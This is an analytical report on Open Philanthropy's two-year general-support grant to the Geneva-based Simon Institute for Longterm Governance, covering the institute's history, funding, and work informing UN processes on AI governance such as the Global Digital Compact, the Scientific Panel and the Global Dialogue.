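# Open Philanthropy's Support for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance

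## The institute, its funder and the UN bodies it tries to inform

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that works on how the United Nations (UN) deals with advanced AI. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded it in 2021 to help international bodies reduce global catastrophic risks, which are risks of very large loss of life or well-being worldwide. In 2023 the institute narrowed its work to AI. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $1,461,194 over two years for general support, which the institute may spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

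The institute has no vote at the UN. It teaches diplomats, introduces them to researchers and comments on draft texts, so any effect it has depends on governments' decisions.

### Founding and theory of change

Seifert and Stauffer met in 2014 while studying international relations, and a year later they founded EA Geneva, a local effective altruism group. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members also accept longtermism, the view that people living far in the future deserve much more weight in today's decisions than they now get. The institute grew out of an EA Geneva working group that had spent three years on how policymaking works and how to improve it. The institute is named after Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist who formalised "bounded rationality", the idea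 that people make decisions under cognitive limits.

In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) set out a theory of change, the steps by which an organisation's work should lead to its goal. They argue that civilization will flourish in the long run only if humanity anticipates and reduces catastrophic risks, and that policymaking, in governments and international organisations, is the most influential way to coordinate on this. They identify four aspects of policymaking that could improve: the stories societies tell about the future, the institutions that might represent future generations, the items on the policy agenda, and the quality of decision-making. The founders chose to work on decision-making, expecting it to build capacity for the other three.

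A year later, *Update on the Simon Institute: Year One* (2022) gave a more practical version of this rather abstract account. Researchers know a good deal about extreme risks but little about how a UN process runs or when it is open to outside input. Diplomats and UN officials know the process but are short of time, and many understood the statistics of rare disasters even less than the founders had expected. A common reaction was to ask why anyone should focus on unlikely events when so much that is already happening seems dangerous. An intermediary with contacts on both sides can pick out the research that matters for a given negotiation, put it into language officials use, and bring the right people together. The institute therefore saw its job as helping officials process information rather than supplying more of it, as most think tanks do.

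In November 2021, for example, the institute held a dinner that brought together senior delegates and officials with biosecurity researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who were coming to Geneva for a meeting of the states that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. The institute spent $6,000 to $7,000 on the dinner, including staff time, and reported that a grantmaker in the field would have paid about $50,000 for it. The $50,000 reflects how much a sympathetic funder valued the contacts and doesn't measure whether the states at the meeting changed what they did.

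The test that the founders set themselves has the same gap. They gave the institute 24 months, until March 2023, after which its governing board would decide whether it had succeeded. Stauffer and Seifert expected to see policymakers using the training, policymakers and longtermists understanding each other's fields better, individuals improving their career plans, and research that could pass peer review. These are all early steps, and none requires governments to adopt a text.

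### Why Geneva, and why the UN

The founders saw several reasons to work at the international level. Reducing a catastrophic risk benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, and some risks, such as nuclear war, arise between countries. The longtermist policy organisations that already existed worked on the United States and Britain, and a little on the European Union. The founders also thought that national security concerns limited what such groups could achieve with any one national government.

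Geneva hosts a large part of the UN system, and almost every government keeps a diplomatic mission there, so a small staff can reach many states without travelling. The founders also pointed to some $17 billion in local foundations, most of it hard to reach from outside the city. They had lived in Geneva since 2014, which probably mattered as much as any of these advantages because their plan depended on personal contacts.

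Whether the UN is worth influencing is a separate question. A commenter on the 2022 update started from the view that it is mediocre and not very relevant. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that the United States and Russia negotiated New START, their treaty limiting nuclear weapons, outside the UN framework, that the Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny budget, and that the US government is reluctant to work through UN structures. The institute claimed less for the UN than this criticism implies. It described the UN as a source of symbolism "with some agenda-setting and policy design power", and hoped that UN texts would give national governments a common reference. On that view, a weak UN text can still be useful, but only if someone in a national government later uses it.

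### Inside engagement or public campaigning

The founders' most debatable choice was to stay out of public view. They planned no advocacy campaigns or policy recommendations of their own for the foreseeable future. They argued that public attention can shift an agenda but can also backfire on an organisation too small to handle the reaction. They planned to work in small groups, within projects run by better-known institutions, and without the effective altruism label.

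Commenting on the announcement, the forum user MichaelA leaned towards this approach but also gave an argument against it. Campaigning on climate change has probably created openings for policy, because politicians know that some people will vote on the issue, and marches and protests seem to have done the same for civil rights. An organisation that only waits for such openings, or creates them from the inside, may therefore be neglecting a useful method in public advocacy.

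Seifert replied that public advocacy creates "windows of implementation" rather than windows of opportunity. Under pressure, he argued, policymakers want to show they are doing something and often choose whatever looks best at that moment. Pressure therefore helps once a good proposal is ready. In 2021 he did not think longtermists had such proposals. He conceded that a group with only one chance might as well try publicity and hope it works.

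He also cited research, much of it American, in which the size of an advocacy campaign's budget did not correlate with its success, while the advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions did. This gives his argument only limited support, because well-connected advocates may choose fights they can win, and comparing campaigns gives little evidence of how an issue reached the agenda. Seifert also argued that international civil servants have no voters to mobilise. MichaelA answered that UN delegates take their positions from governments, which do have voters, and recalled cases where public opinion seemed to have influenced states' positions on nuclear weapons treaties. That seems right, and it matters here because delegates negotiate UN resolutions.

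Much of the disagreement is about timing. Seifert expected most of the institute's impact to come 5 to 20 years later, after it had earned a reputation. If the important decisions come sooner, building trust slowly seems less worthwhile. States were negotiating a text on AI only three years later.

Despite its caution, the institute struggled to win over early funders. It sent EA Funds, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement, six proposals for about $600,000 in total and received $46,000. The Simon Institute understood the main worry to be its short record of policy work that took possible harms into account. It ran on about CHF 144,000 (roughly $156,000) in its first year. By July 2022 it had received larger sums, and the forum's encyclopedia entry, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, lists $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing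 Fund.

### The turn to AI

In 2022 the institute still chose to work on the governance of extreme risks in general. It said this suited international discussion and kept it from looking partisan. Only the most ambitious of its three budgets, at about CHF 8 million, included specialist teams for AI and biosecurity.

A year later it dropped everything but AI. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile in a directory of digital policy organisations, says briefly that the institute recognised AI as "one of the most consequential technologies of our time". This does not explain why the earlier reasons for breadth had stopped applying. The most likely explanation is that the UN had changed. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the Secretary-General published his ideas for a digital agreement in May 2023, and in October he convened an expert body on AI. Talking about AI in Geneva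 no longer sounded like advocacy for an unusual cause, and the institute would soon have a negotiation to work on.

The institute now describes its subject as frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It has also moved away from its early restraint, responding to successive drafts in 2024 and recommending designs for new UN bodies in 2025. It still prefers to work directly with diplomats.

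### The funder

This narrowing put the institute in a field that Open Philanthropy had funded since 2015. Open Philanthropy, whose largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it took on more outside donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. Its AI programme funds technical safety research, training for people entering the field, and governance work. Technical safety research alone received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. According to the letter, the programme deliberately spreads its grants across approaches and follows no single theory of how to make AI go well. The institute's grant is small by these standards,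 with a year of it equal to about a thousandth of Open Philanthropy's annual giving, which its review of 2023 put at more than $750 million.

### How AI reached the General Assembly

The UN process that the institute set out to inform began with *Our Common Agenda*, a report that Secretary-General António Guterres published in September 2021. Its proposals included a Global Digital Compact and a regular report on global risks. *Our Common Agenda* could bring subjects to governments' attention but did not commit them to anything. The Simon Institute counted 17 of the report's 69 proposals as relevant to longtermist goals. According to the institute, the term "existential risk" (a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) got into the text through personal contacts that the philosopher Toby Ord and staff from two research and advocacy groups had in the Secretary-General's office. If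 that is accurate, it is a fair example of successful inside engagement, though not by the institute.

On 26 October 2023 Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* page, so they could not commit a government. The body's final report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, argued for acting through the UN because 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside it. The members recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a policy dialogue between states and five other measures.

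The Advisory Body released its final report in a UN press release on 19 September 2024. Three days later the General Assembly adopted the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, in which member states committed to creating a panel and a dialogue. Three days was too short for the final report to shape the wording, so any influence the Advisory Body had must have come earlier, through its interim report of December 2023 and its consultations. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. It excludes military uses and left nearly everything about the two new bodies for later negotiation.

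That negotiation took up much of 2025. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* timetable shows a call for written submissions in February, a zero draft (the first full text put before states) on 19 March, and at least five readings by mid-May. On 26 August the Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives less than the Advisory Body had asked for:

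| | Advisory Body's proposal | What states adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reports | An annual report, quarterly digests, and ad hoc reports on new risks | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs as needed |
| Meetings of the dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| AI incidents | Voluntary sharing of significant incidents | Not among the listed topics |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments how likely a danger is but not which law to pass. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI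 Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, sees the Panel's difficulty as balancing independence and expertise against political legitimacy, and that tension is built into the appointment process. The Panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the journalist Maria Ressa.

At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Panel presents its report, and governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss it. States launched the Dialogue in September 2025 and held the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026; the next is due in New York in 2027. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. Its two co-chairs write a summary, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this summary carries less political weight because states do not negotiate it.

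The development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is only one of seven topics that the UN General Assembly listed for the Dialogue. Others include human rights, open-source software and help for developing countries. The resolution does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic risk. It gives neither body the power to inspect models or regulate companies, and the UN Secretariat must support both from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions.

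Unlike at the first Dialogue, the co-chairs of the second will hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, expected in 2027. At that review, states may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

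## The grant and the reasons given for it

Open Philanthropy has published only three sentences about its $1,461,194 grant. They cover the terms, the AI focus area and, briefly, what the institute does.

The page has no date. The grant was most likely made in April 2024, because Open Philanthropy lists it next to an $828,049 grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, which copies the funder's grant records, dates earlier support for that think tank to April 2024. If the two grants were made together, the Simon Institute's two years of funding ended in spring 2026. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, does not appear to have announced a second grant or a renewal.

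### The published rationale

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures list the same grant on their websites but describe the institute differently. Open Philanthropy says the institute works through multilateral governance (cooperation among many states) to reduce global catastrophic risks and "promote agency for present and future generations". Good Ventures describes a Geneva think tank that fosters international cooperation on governing frontier AI. A reader could conclude from the first description that the grant supports work on how the UN handles extreme risks in general, and from the second that it supports work on AI alone.

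The difference in wording between the two pages probably means little. The Good Ventures wording is identical to the opening of the Effective Altruism Forum's current encyclopedia entry on the institute, so it most likely began as the institute's description of itself. The broader wording fits the institute's mission before it narrowed its work to AI in 2023, at least several months before the grant. The focus area, which is AI on both pages, is a better guide to what interested the funder. Neither page gives the funder's reasons for choosing this institute or what the institute would have to achieve for the grant to succeed.

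Short grant pages like this one are normal for Open Philanthropy. Until September 2016 it generally published an in-depth account of most grants. It still does so for some, but no longer by default. It explains that clear writing takes staff time and that it sometimes prefers not to publish its views, for instance because the recipient is uncomfortable with them. It also wants to be able to stay quiet in such cases without the silence looking unusual. As intended, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's page is short because staff were busy or because Open Philanthropy preferred not to publish something.

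There is a decent case for discretion in this kind of work, because the institute depends on diplomats' trust and a public memo on which delegations might be open to persuasion could damage that trust. But Open Philanthropy also says it wants philanthropists to share their "research, reasoning, results and mistakes" so that others can learn from them, and another funder considering the institute can learn almost nothing from three sentences. Open Philanthropy could have added a paragraph on the results it hoped for with little effort and without revealing anything confidential.

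### Likely reasons

Readers therefore have to infer why Open Philanthropy made the grant. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy described its AI programme as funding an "ecosystem" of institutions and projects that work on the technical and governance problems of rapidly improving AI. This description fits the institute, but it also fits nearly everyone else in the field.

Open Philanthropy's other grants are more informative. It gave $1,167,513 in two grants to the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss AI's dangers. It gave $828,049 for salaries and running costs to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank whose subjects include international governance. According to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*, Open Philanthropy also gave €720,000 (about $770,000) to Longview, which advises large donors, for a project with the OECD, an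 organisation of mostly rich countries. The project was to develop policies that could reduce existential risks from AI.

These groups try to reach governments by different routes, and the Simon Institute offered one through the UN. Open Philanthropy most likely wanted to support work on each route without having decided which would matter most. This fits its chief executive's later description of spreading AI grants across several approaches. The sums are also of the same order of magnitude, which suggests that the institute's grant was fairly ordinary for this group.

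Timing probably mattered too. If the grant was made in April 2024, it came about five months before states adopted the Global Digital Compact. The institute had already spent three years building contacts in Geneva, which a new organisation could not have done in five months. It had also dropped its other subjects, so it fitted easily into an AI programme.

In 2025 the funder recommended $11,510,081 over two years for general support of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, about fourteen times the earlier grant. The difference is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy thought less of the Simon Institute. The two organisations may have had very different plans for growth, and a funder can reasonably put more money into national policy, where governments can pass binding laws, without thinking badly of work at the UN.

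A fuller case for the grant would have tried to quantify how the money would affect outcomes. The commenter who doubted the UN's relevance asked for this in 2022, under the Simon Institute's year-one update. They asked how much $4 million would improve *Our Common Agenda* and how much money that agenda would influence. They also offered a rough model, which they guessed was wrong, in which the institute affects the agenda, the agenda affects the UN's development goals and the goals affect foreign aid. Seifert thanked the commenter but replied that a response in depth was "continuously not the best use of time". Aid budgets would have been a poor measure of work on AI, but neither the institute nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published a better model.

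### Earlier funders and the worry about harm

Open Philanthropy's money came after three years in which the institute's finances were often precarious. When Seifert and Stauffer announced the institute in March 2021, they had funding for themselves until the end of that year and sought between $113,000 and about $2 million. EA Funds turned down most of what they requested. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, rejected without comment an application for network-building. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, found the institute promising but thought its record was too short to recommend it.

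By the institute's account, funders worried mainly that well-meant policy work could make things worse. An inexperienced group might confuse officials about key concepts, put off allies, or crowd out better work before it starts. Funders also found an organisation harder to assess than two individuals, and feared it would be harder to shut down if it failed. The EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the EA Funds, therefore paid for a minimal version of the institute and planned to reassess it after March 2022. Until then, the institute agreed not to pursue any other grant above CHF 100,000. This caution left the institute with very little money to build the track record that funders wanted.

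The institute replied that its first year had shown that international policy work could be done at low risk. It made no policy recommendations of its own and always worked with subject experts. People with experience of international policy had told it that the work was not particularly risky, while those who knew the UN less well worried more. The institute argued that a lack of money also created risk, because a tiny staff cannot handle a crisis.

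The last point is reasonable. The rest is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the institute's own evaluation and on feedback from unnamed people. The harms are also slow and hard to see. If a delegate leaves a workshop thinking that existential risk is a frivolous concern of rich countries, nobody may notice for years. A first year without visible harm is therefore only weak evidence of care. The commenter on the update thought that EA Funds had not really trusted the founders' judgment, and was unsure that the update would change that.

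Meanwhile the institute ran on small sums. Besides the $46,000 from EA Funds, it listed about CHF 68,000 from private donors, CHF 50,000 from the Swiss government for a project on existential risk governance, and CHF 30,000 through the Geneva Science-Policy Interface for a pandemic exercise. The four sums total roughly CHF 190,000, more than the CHF 144,000 it reported receiving, probably because the last two were signed agreements that had not yet been paid in full. In April 2022 Seifert was the only full-time employee, with a salary guaranteed until June. Stauffer worked at most 60% for the institute and was paid by the University of Geneva.

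### The FTX money

The institute's finances changed within months, when the Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had earlier turned the institute down, decided on their larger grants. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, intended its $820,000 for the institute's work with the UN on preventing existential risks. In a later comment on the update, Seifert wrote that the institute had secured around two years of funding.

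About two-thirds of the roughly $1.2 million from the two funds depended on FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned, and Fortune (2022) reported that they believed the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants. Press reports and grant listings do not make clear whether the institute had already collected its money, or whether it later kept or returned any. The forum's encyclopedia entry from July 2022 counts the $820,000 as received, but the Future Fund's listing called it a recommended grant. Any payment or repayment should appear in the institute's lifetime fundraising history, which the current entry links to.

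Other recipients fared very differently. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a technical AI safety group, returned its grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative costs. In *Funding from FTX*, ARC said the decision was straightforward because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants and had poorer prospects of raising more. FTX sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that the suit made it very difficult for Lightcone to raise money until the parties settled, and that the settlement was expensive. The Simon Institute was still holding workshops in September 2023, so either the FTX money had arrived or the institute managed without it.

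### The size of the grant

Open Philanthropy's grant averages about $730,600 a year, 4.7 times the institute's first-year income of about $156,000. The budgets the institute published in 2021 and 2022 are a better guide to what the grant could fund.

| Budget | Amount | What it would pay for | Grant compared with budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, lower | $113,000 | About one full-time post, to the end of 2022 | 13 times |
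| 2021, upper | About $2 million | About seven full-time posts for two years | 73% |
| 2022, minimal | $650,000 | Both founders full-time for two years | 2.2 times |
| 2022, mainline | $4.3 million | A team for *Our Common Agenda* until 2025 | 34% |
| 2022, ambitious | $8.6 million | Added specialist teams for AI and biosecurity | 17% |

The upper budget of 2021 comes to about $143,000 per full-time post per year, including events, travel, office space and a reserve. At that rate the grant would support about five people, a substantial team by the institute's earlier standards but far smaller than the founders had wanted in 2022. Dropping its other subjects probably let the institute do serious work on AI for much less than the $8.6 million budget.

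### General support and credit for results

General support can pay for salaries, rent, travel or a reserve, and the institute can redirect it when plans change. This is useful in UN work because the calendar is unreliable. In 2022 the institute built its plans around the UN's Summit of the Future, then due in September 2023. States held it a year later, and a grant tied to the original date could have run out before then. General support also lets staff respond to a draft text within days without first asking a funder's permission.

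The drawback of general support is that nobody can trace a particular result to a particular grant. The OECD project had a stated task, so the funder can check whether anyone carried it out. The Simon Institute's grant was combined with its other funding. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $364,000, also for general support. If that covered the same year as half of Open Philanthropy's grant, Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the combined sum. One could then credit it with two-thirds of every workshop and briefing the two grants paid for, but only as an accounting convention.

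The grant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, may be much larger or smaller. It could be close to zero if another donor would have provided the money, or everything the institute achieved in those two years if it would otherwise have closed. Most likely the institute would have shrunk and kept the work it valued most, in which case the grant paid for the work it would have cut first.

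Adding up counterfactual claims can also count the same impact twice. Suppose a training programme worth 100 units needs grants from two funders. If either funder withdrew, the programme would not go ahead, so each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 100, for a total of 200. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. In this example, whichever funder joins first adds nothing and the other adds 100, so each is credited with 50.

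The commenter on the 2022 update was unsure of the institute's value on either measure, because it had worked mostly through collaborations. A fair division of credit has to include its partners as well as the funders. A budget showing what the institute would have dropped without Open Philanthropy's money would make the calculation much easier.

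## What the institute did at the UN

Open Philanthropy's grant probably covered April 2024 to spring 2026. The institute had finished much of its best-documented work before then, so the grant is unlikely to have paid for that work.

| Work | Date | Relation to the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports with the UN's disaster risk office | 2023 | Before |
| Submission to the Global Digital Compact | Early 2023 | Before |
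| Workshops on foresight and new technology | January and September 2023 | Before |
| Response to the Compact's zero draft | April 2024 | At about the same time |
| Responses to later drafts of the Compact | 2024 | Probably during |
| Recommendations on the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 2025 | During |
| Negotiation workshops for diplomats | Most likely 2025 | During |
| Side event at the first Global Dialogue | July 2026 | Probably after |

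The end date is approximate, because unspent money can last longer than two years. The institute's work in 2023 produced documents that anyone can read and criticise, but most of the public evidence for the grant years consists of short descriptions of activities.

### Two reports on catastrophic risk

Much of the institute's early UN work was in disaster policy. In 2015 states adopted the Sendai Framework, a fifteen-year plan for reducing losses from disasters, and in 2022 and 2023 they held a midterm review of it. The institute spoke at the review's high-level meeting and delivered a thematic study on emerging technologies. Digital Watch describes the study as the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change.

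The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) published the study, *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, in 2023. It covers biotechnology and AI. It first claims that the risks of new technologies were often small in the past compared with their benefits. It then argues that technology now changes so fast that the people who manage risk struggle to keep up, which makes a worst case on a global scale increasingly likely. Nuclear weapons are an exception to the first claim, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

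The most useful point for a UN audience was probably that, according to UNDRR, existential risk and technological hazards both fall within the scope of the Sendai Framework. If so, disaster officials can work on AI without asking states for a new mandate, which would make it easier to start. But officials who plan for floods and earthquakes still know little about AI companies and have no power over them.

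The second report, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), examined which hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. It defined such a catastrophe as the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population, or a change in humanity's course from which humanity could still recover. Stauffer was the first author and Seifert the last. Their co-authors came from UNDRR, the International Science Council (a global association of scientific bodies), University College London and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

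The study drew on a literature review, two online consultations with experts and a survey. In the survey, specialists judged which hazards could escalate, working from a list of 302 that UNDRR and the International Science Council had already compiled, from pesticides to near-Earth objects. The level of agreement for each hazard was calculated from 254 responses. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, or 100%, compared with 38 of 77 for flash floods, or 49%. The final list consists of the ten hazards with the highest agreement, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and antimicrobial resistance.

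A weakness of this method is that a hazard needed only five answers to qualify, so five people who agreed with one another could put it ahead of a hazard that 60 out of 70 respondents endorsed. It also seems a little odd that the list includes harmful algal blooms but omits near-Earth objects, since the paper gives an asteroid impact as an example of an event that could directly cause human extinction.

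AI was not among the 302 hazards, so the survey could not measure agreement about it. Respondents raised AI and climate change as gaps, but Stauffer and colleagues do not report how many did. Drawing on the literature, they argued that AI can make many other hazards worse. States might deploy autonomous weapons and AI-enhanced cyberattacks, automated decision-making might escalate a crisis between governments, and misuse of AI in biology might produce deadlier pathogens. They also discussed misalignment, in which a system fails to follow its creators' goals because they conveyed them imperfectly. They concluded that transformative AI could be a primary driver of existential risk.

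That conclusion rests much more on published research and the authors' judgement than on the 254 responses, and a diplomat skimming the summary could easily miss this. The institute also paid for the literature review and the survey, as the report discloses. The UNDRR and International Science Council staff who put their names to the report presumably did so with care. Still, the report is better evidence that the institute could get a UN office to work with it than that the UN had independently reached the same view of AI.

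The authors suggested that the next update of the hazard list take AI and climate change into account. They also wanted governments to look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing, and to plan around how far a hazard could spread, since risk assessments tend to favour likely, frequent events.

Sundaram and Mani write in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned their review to help prepare the 2023 report. It is probably the literature review that the institute funded, with later material added. So although it came out during the grant, it is weak evidence that UNDRR was still interested in the subject.

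For their review, Sundaram and Mani searched a database of academic papers for the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the publications, those in South America for 3.4% and those in Africa for 1.1%. They found no institution in Asia or Africa that focused explicitly on these risks. This matters for the institute's work because more than a quarter of UN member states are African, so anyone who brings this research to the General Assembly must persuade the governments of many countries whose scholars wrote almost none of it.

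### Proposals for the Global Digital Compact

In 2022 the Simon Institute wrote that its theory of change did not focus on producing policy recommendations of its own. Within about a year it had sent the UN a set of them, in *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, a submission by the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Staff held three workshops, read what other organisations had submitted by 31 January 2023 and looked for a subject that would complement it. They chose foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The submission had four main requests:

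- The UN should build up its AI expertise. Scholarships would send experts from poorer countries to AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London, and a proposed UN Futures Lab would hire people to forecast what AI could do.
- Organisations that audit advanced AI should coordinate through an international forum. The institute's model was the Regulatory Cooperation Forum of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where nuclear regulators share experience.
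- States and companies should report AI incidents publicly and to compatible standards, and people who work on advanced systems should have whistleblowing rights.
- Standards bodies should develop safety standards that can vary with national values and laws but remain compatible with each other.

These are modest requests. People who compare AI with nuclear energy are usually thinking of the IAEA's inspectors, but the institute picked one of the agency's least intrusive activities. It said audits would benefit everyone because companies are "eager to prove their trustworthiness" before they deploy a system. That seems plausible if a company can keep the result private, but much less plausible if the audit could delay a release.

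The institute justified the focus on foundation models by arguing that different worries about AI share a cause. Developers cannot explain how these models reach their conclusions, and no one reliably holds developers to account. It said better tools for interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and stronger accountability would therefore help with bias and misinformation today and with a loss of human control later. The argument was politically clever because it gave human rights groups and people worried about extinction a reason to support the same text.

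It is only partly right as an account of the risks. A government that uses AI for surveillance may understand its system well and be getting what it wants. Interpretability does not prevent that, and accountability helps only if someone can hold the government to account.

The submission also has a small technical error. It describes Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, as "a set of hard-coded rules". Anthropic trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, and the model can still break them. Few diplomats would have noticed or cared, but the institute mainly offers them accurate explanations of technical work, and the difference between a rule that a system cannot break and one that it has learned to follow is central to AI safety.

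The institute's next known text on the Compact, a seven-page response to the zero draft that states received in April 2024, was more demanding. SebastianSchmidt (2024) summarised the response for the effective altruism community on 27 April in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. The institute praised the draft for proposing four new bodies or mechanisms rather than only vague principles, and for building on existing efforts. It also identified four gaps in the draft.

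The draft treated AI as a single technology. The institute wanted states to distinguish narrow AI from advanced AI, so that they could be careful with the most powerful systems and still spread AI's benefits widely. It also wanted states to agree on red lines, or thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. The institute thought the draft should have acknowledged how much the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain, presumably through inputs such as minerals and data labelling. The draft also did not settle where or how governments would make decisions about AI.

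Of these, the red lines and the question of where decisions would be made went furthest beyond the 2023 submission. A red line requires states to say in advance what they would not accept, which a forum for auditors does not. The point about the Global South was fair, but it looks more tactical, since a text that needs support from nearly every government has to offer something to those that do not build advanced AI.

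The grant almost certainly did not pay for this response, since the two appeared at about the same time. Digital Watch reports that the institute responded to several versions of the text during 2024. The later responses probably fell within the grant period, but less is public about what the institute asked for in them.

### Designing the Panel and the Dialogue

In September 2024 states adopted the Compact, in which they promised to create a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue. During 2025 the institute made recommendations on the design of both bodies and produced a report on how to structure them. Of the institute's written work, this fits most clearly within the grant.

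According to *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, the page for a San Francisco gathering, the institute's priority until September 2025 was a Panel that could quickly build consensus on new AI capabilities and risks, support evidence-based discussion between governments, and win the backing of both the United States and China. The first and last of these goals conflict, because a panel that reports quickly on dangerous capabilities will sometimes embarrass the two countries whose companies build them and whose backing the institute thought it needed.

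Stauffer also contributed to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a proposal for the international AI summits, which are held outside the UN and began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. It recommended that the summits keep their focus on advanced AI, with a core track for the leading AI countries and companies and a second track for more governments to discuss AI in the public interest. The summits would also engage regularly with the UN, for example by sharing information and aligning their schedules, partly to gain legitimacy.

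Under this plan, governments would do much of their work on the most powerful systems in a small group, with the UN in a supporting role. This is one answer to the question the institute had raised about the zero draft. The memo does not necessarily represent the institute's position, since Stauffer was one of 30 authors, and Velasco and colleagues state that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

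### Contact with the UN AI Advisory Body

No public record shows that the institute advised the UN AI Advisory Body, which proposed the Panel and the Dialogue. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body launched its Interim Report* describes an online form through which anyone could comment on the interim report of December 2023. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute used the form and published its answers in *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, arguing that the interim report was too favourable to openness in AI and should be more explicit about the risks. The Simon Institute does not appear to have published anything similar.

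The final report doesn't show whether institute staff attended a consultation or expert session, or answered the survey on AI risks. Its annexes list consultations by event and expert sessions by theme, without naming the organisations that took part. More than 340 experts answered the survey in May 2024, all in a personal capacity. No one from the institute was a member of the Advisory Body.

The one indirect link is Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, who sat on the Advisory Body. His membership shows that he and the institute moved in the same circles, but not that he passed on its ideas. He had a long interest in AI risk and hardly needed the institute's prompting to raise the subject.

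Even if evidence of contact turned up, little of that contact could be credited to the grant. The Advisory Body held most of its listed consultations between January and May 2024, before or just after Open Philanthropy's money arrived.

### Training diplomats

The institute has also spent much effort on teaching. Digital Watch lists a three-part briefing series on AI governance for missions in Geneva and courses for missions in New York, in English and French. Staff have demonstrated live what AI models can do, and have briefed diplomats on how governments might share AI's benefits between countries and on compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs. They also offer talks and courses on request.

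Digital Watch does not date the courses, so some may have taken place before the grant, as two workshops did. In January 2023 the institute brought together academics, civil society and UN officials to discuss how the UN could use forecasting and manage risks from technologies such as AI. In September 2023 it held a workshop on frontier technologies with the UN Futures Lab Network.

There is a good case for this kind of work because a diplomat at a small mission may cover many subjects and have no AI specialist to call at home. The French courses also make sense because many African governments work in French. A live demonstration can persuade someone who would soon forget a briefing paper. But the lessons go out of date quickly. A delegate who saw a model demonstrated in 2024 would have had a badly outdated picture of AI by the time the first Global Dialogue met. Diplomats also change posts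 every few years.

It is hard to judge how many people the training reached. The last published total comes from the Simon Institute's review of its first year, when 504 people attended 18 events, an average of 28 per event. The institute does not seem to have published a similar review of the grant years. A list of courses with dates, attendance and the missions represented would take little work to produce. It would show whether the courses reached the delegates who later negotiated the texts, though it would not prove that the courses changed anything.

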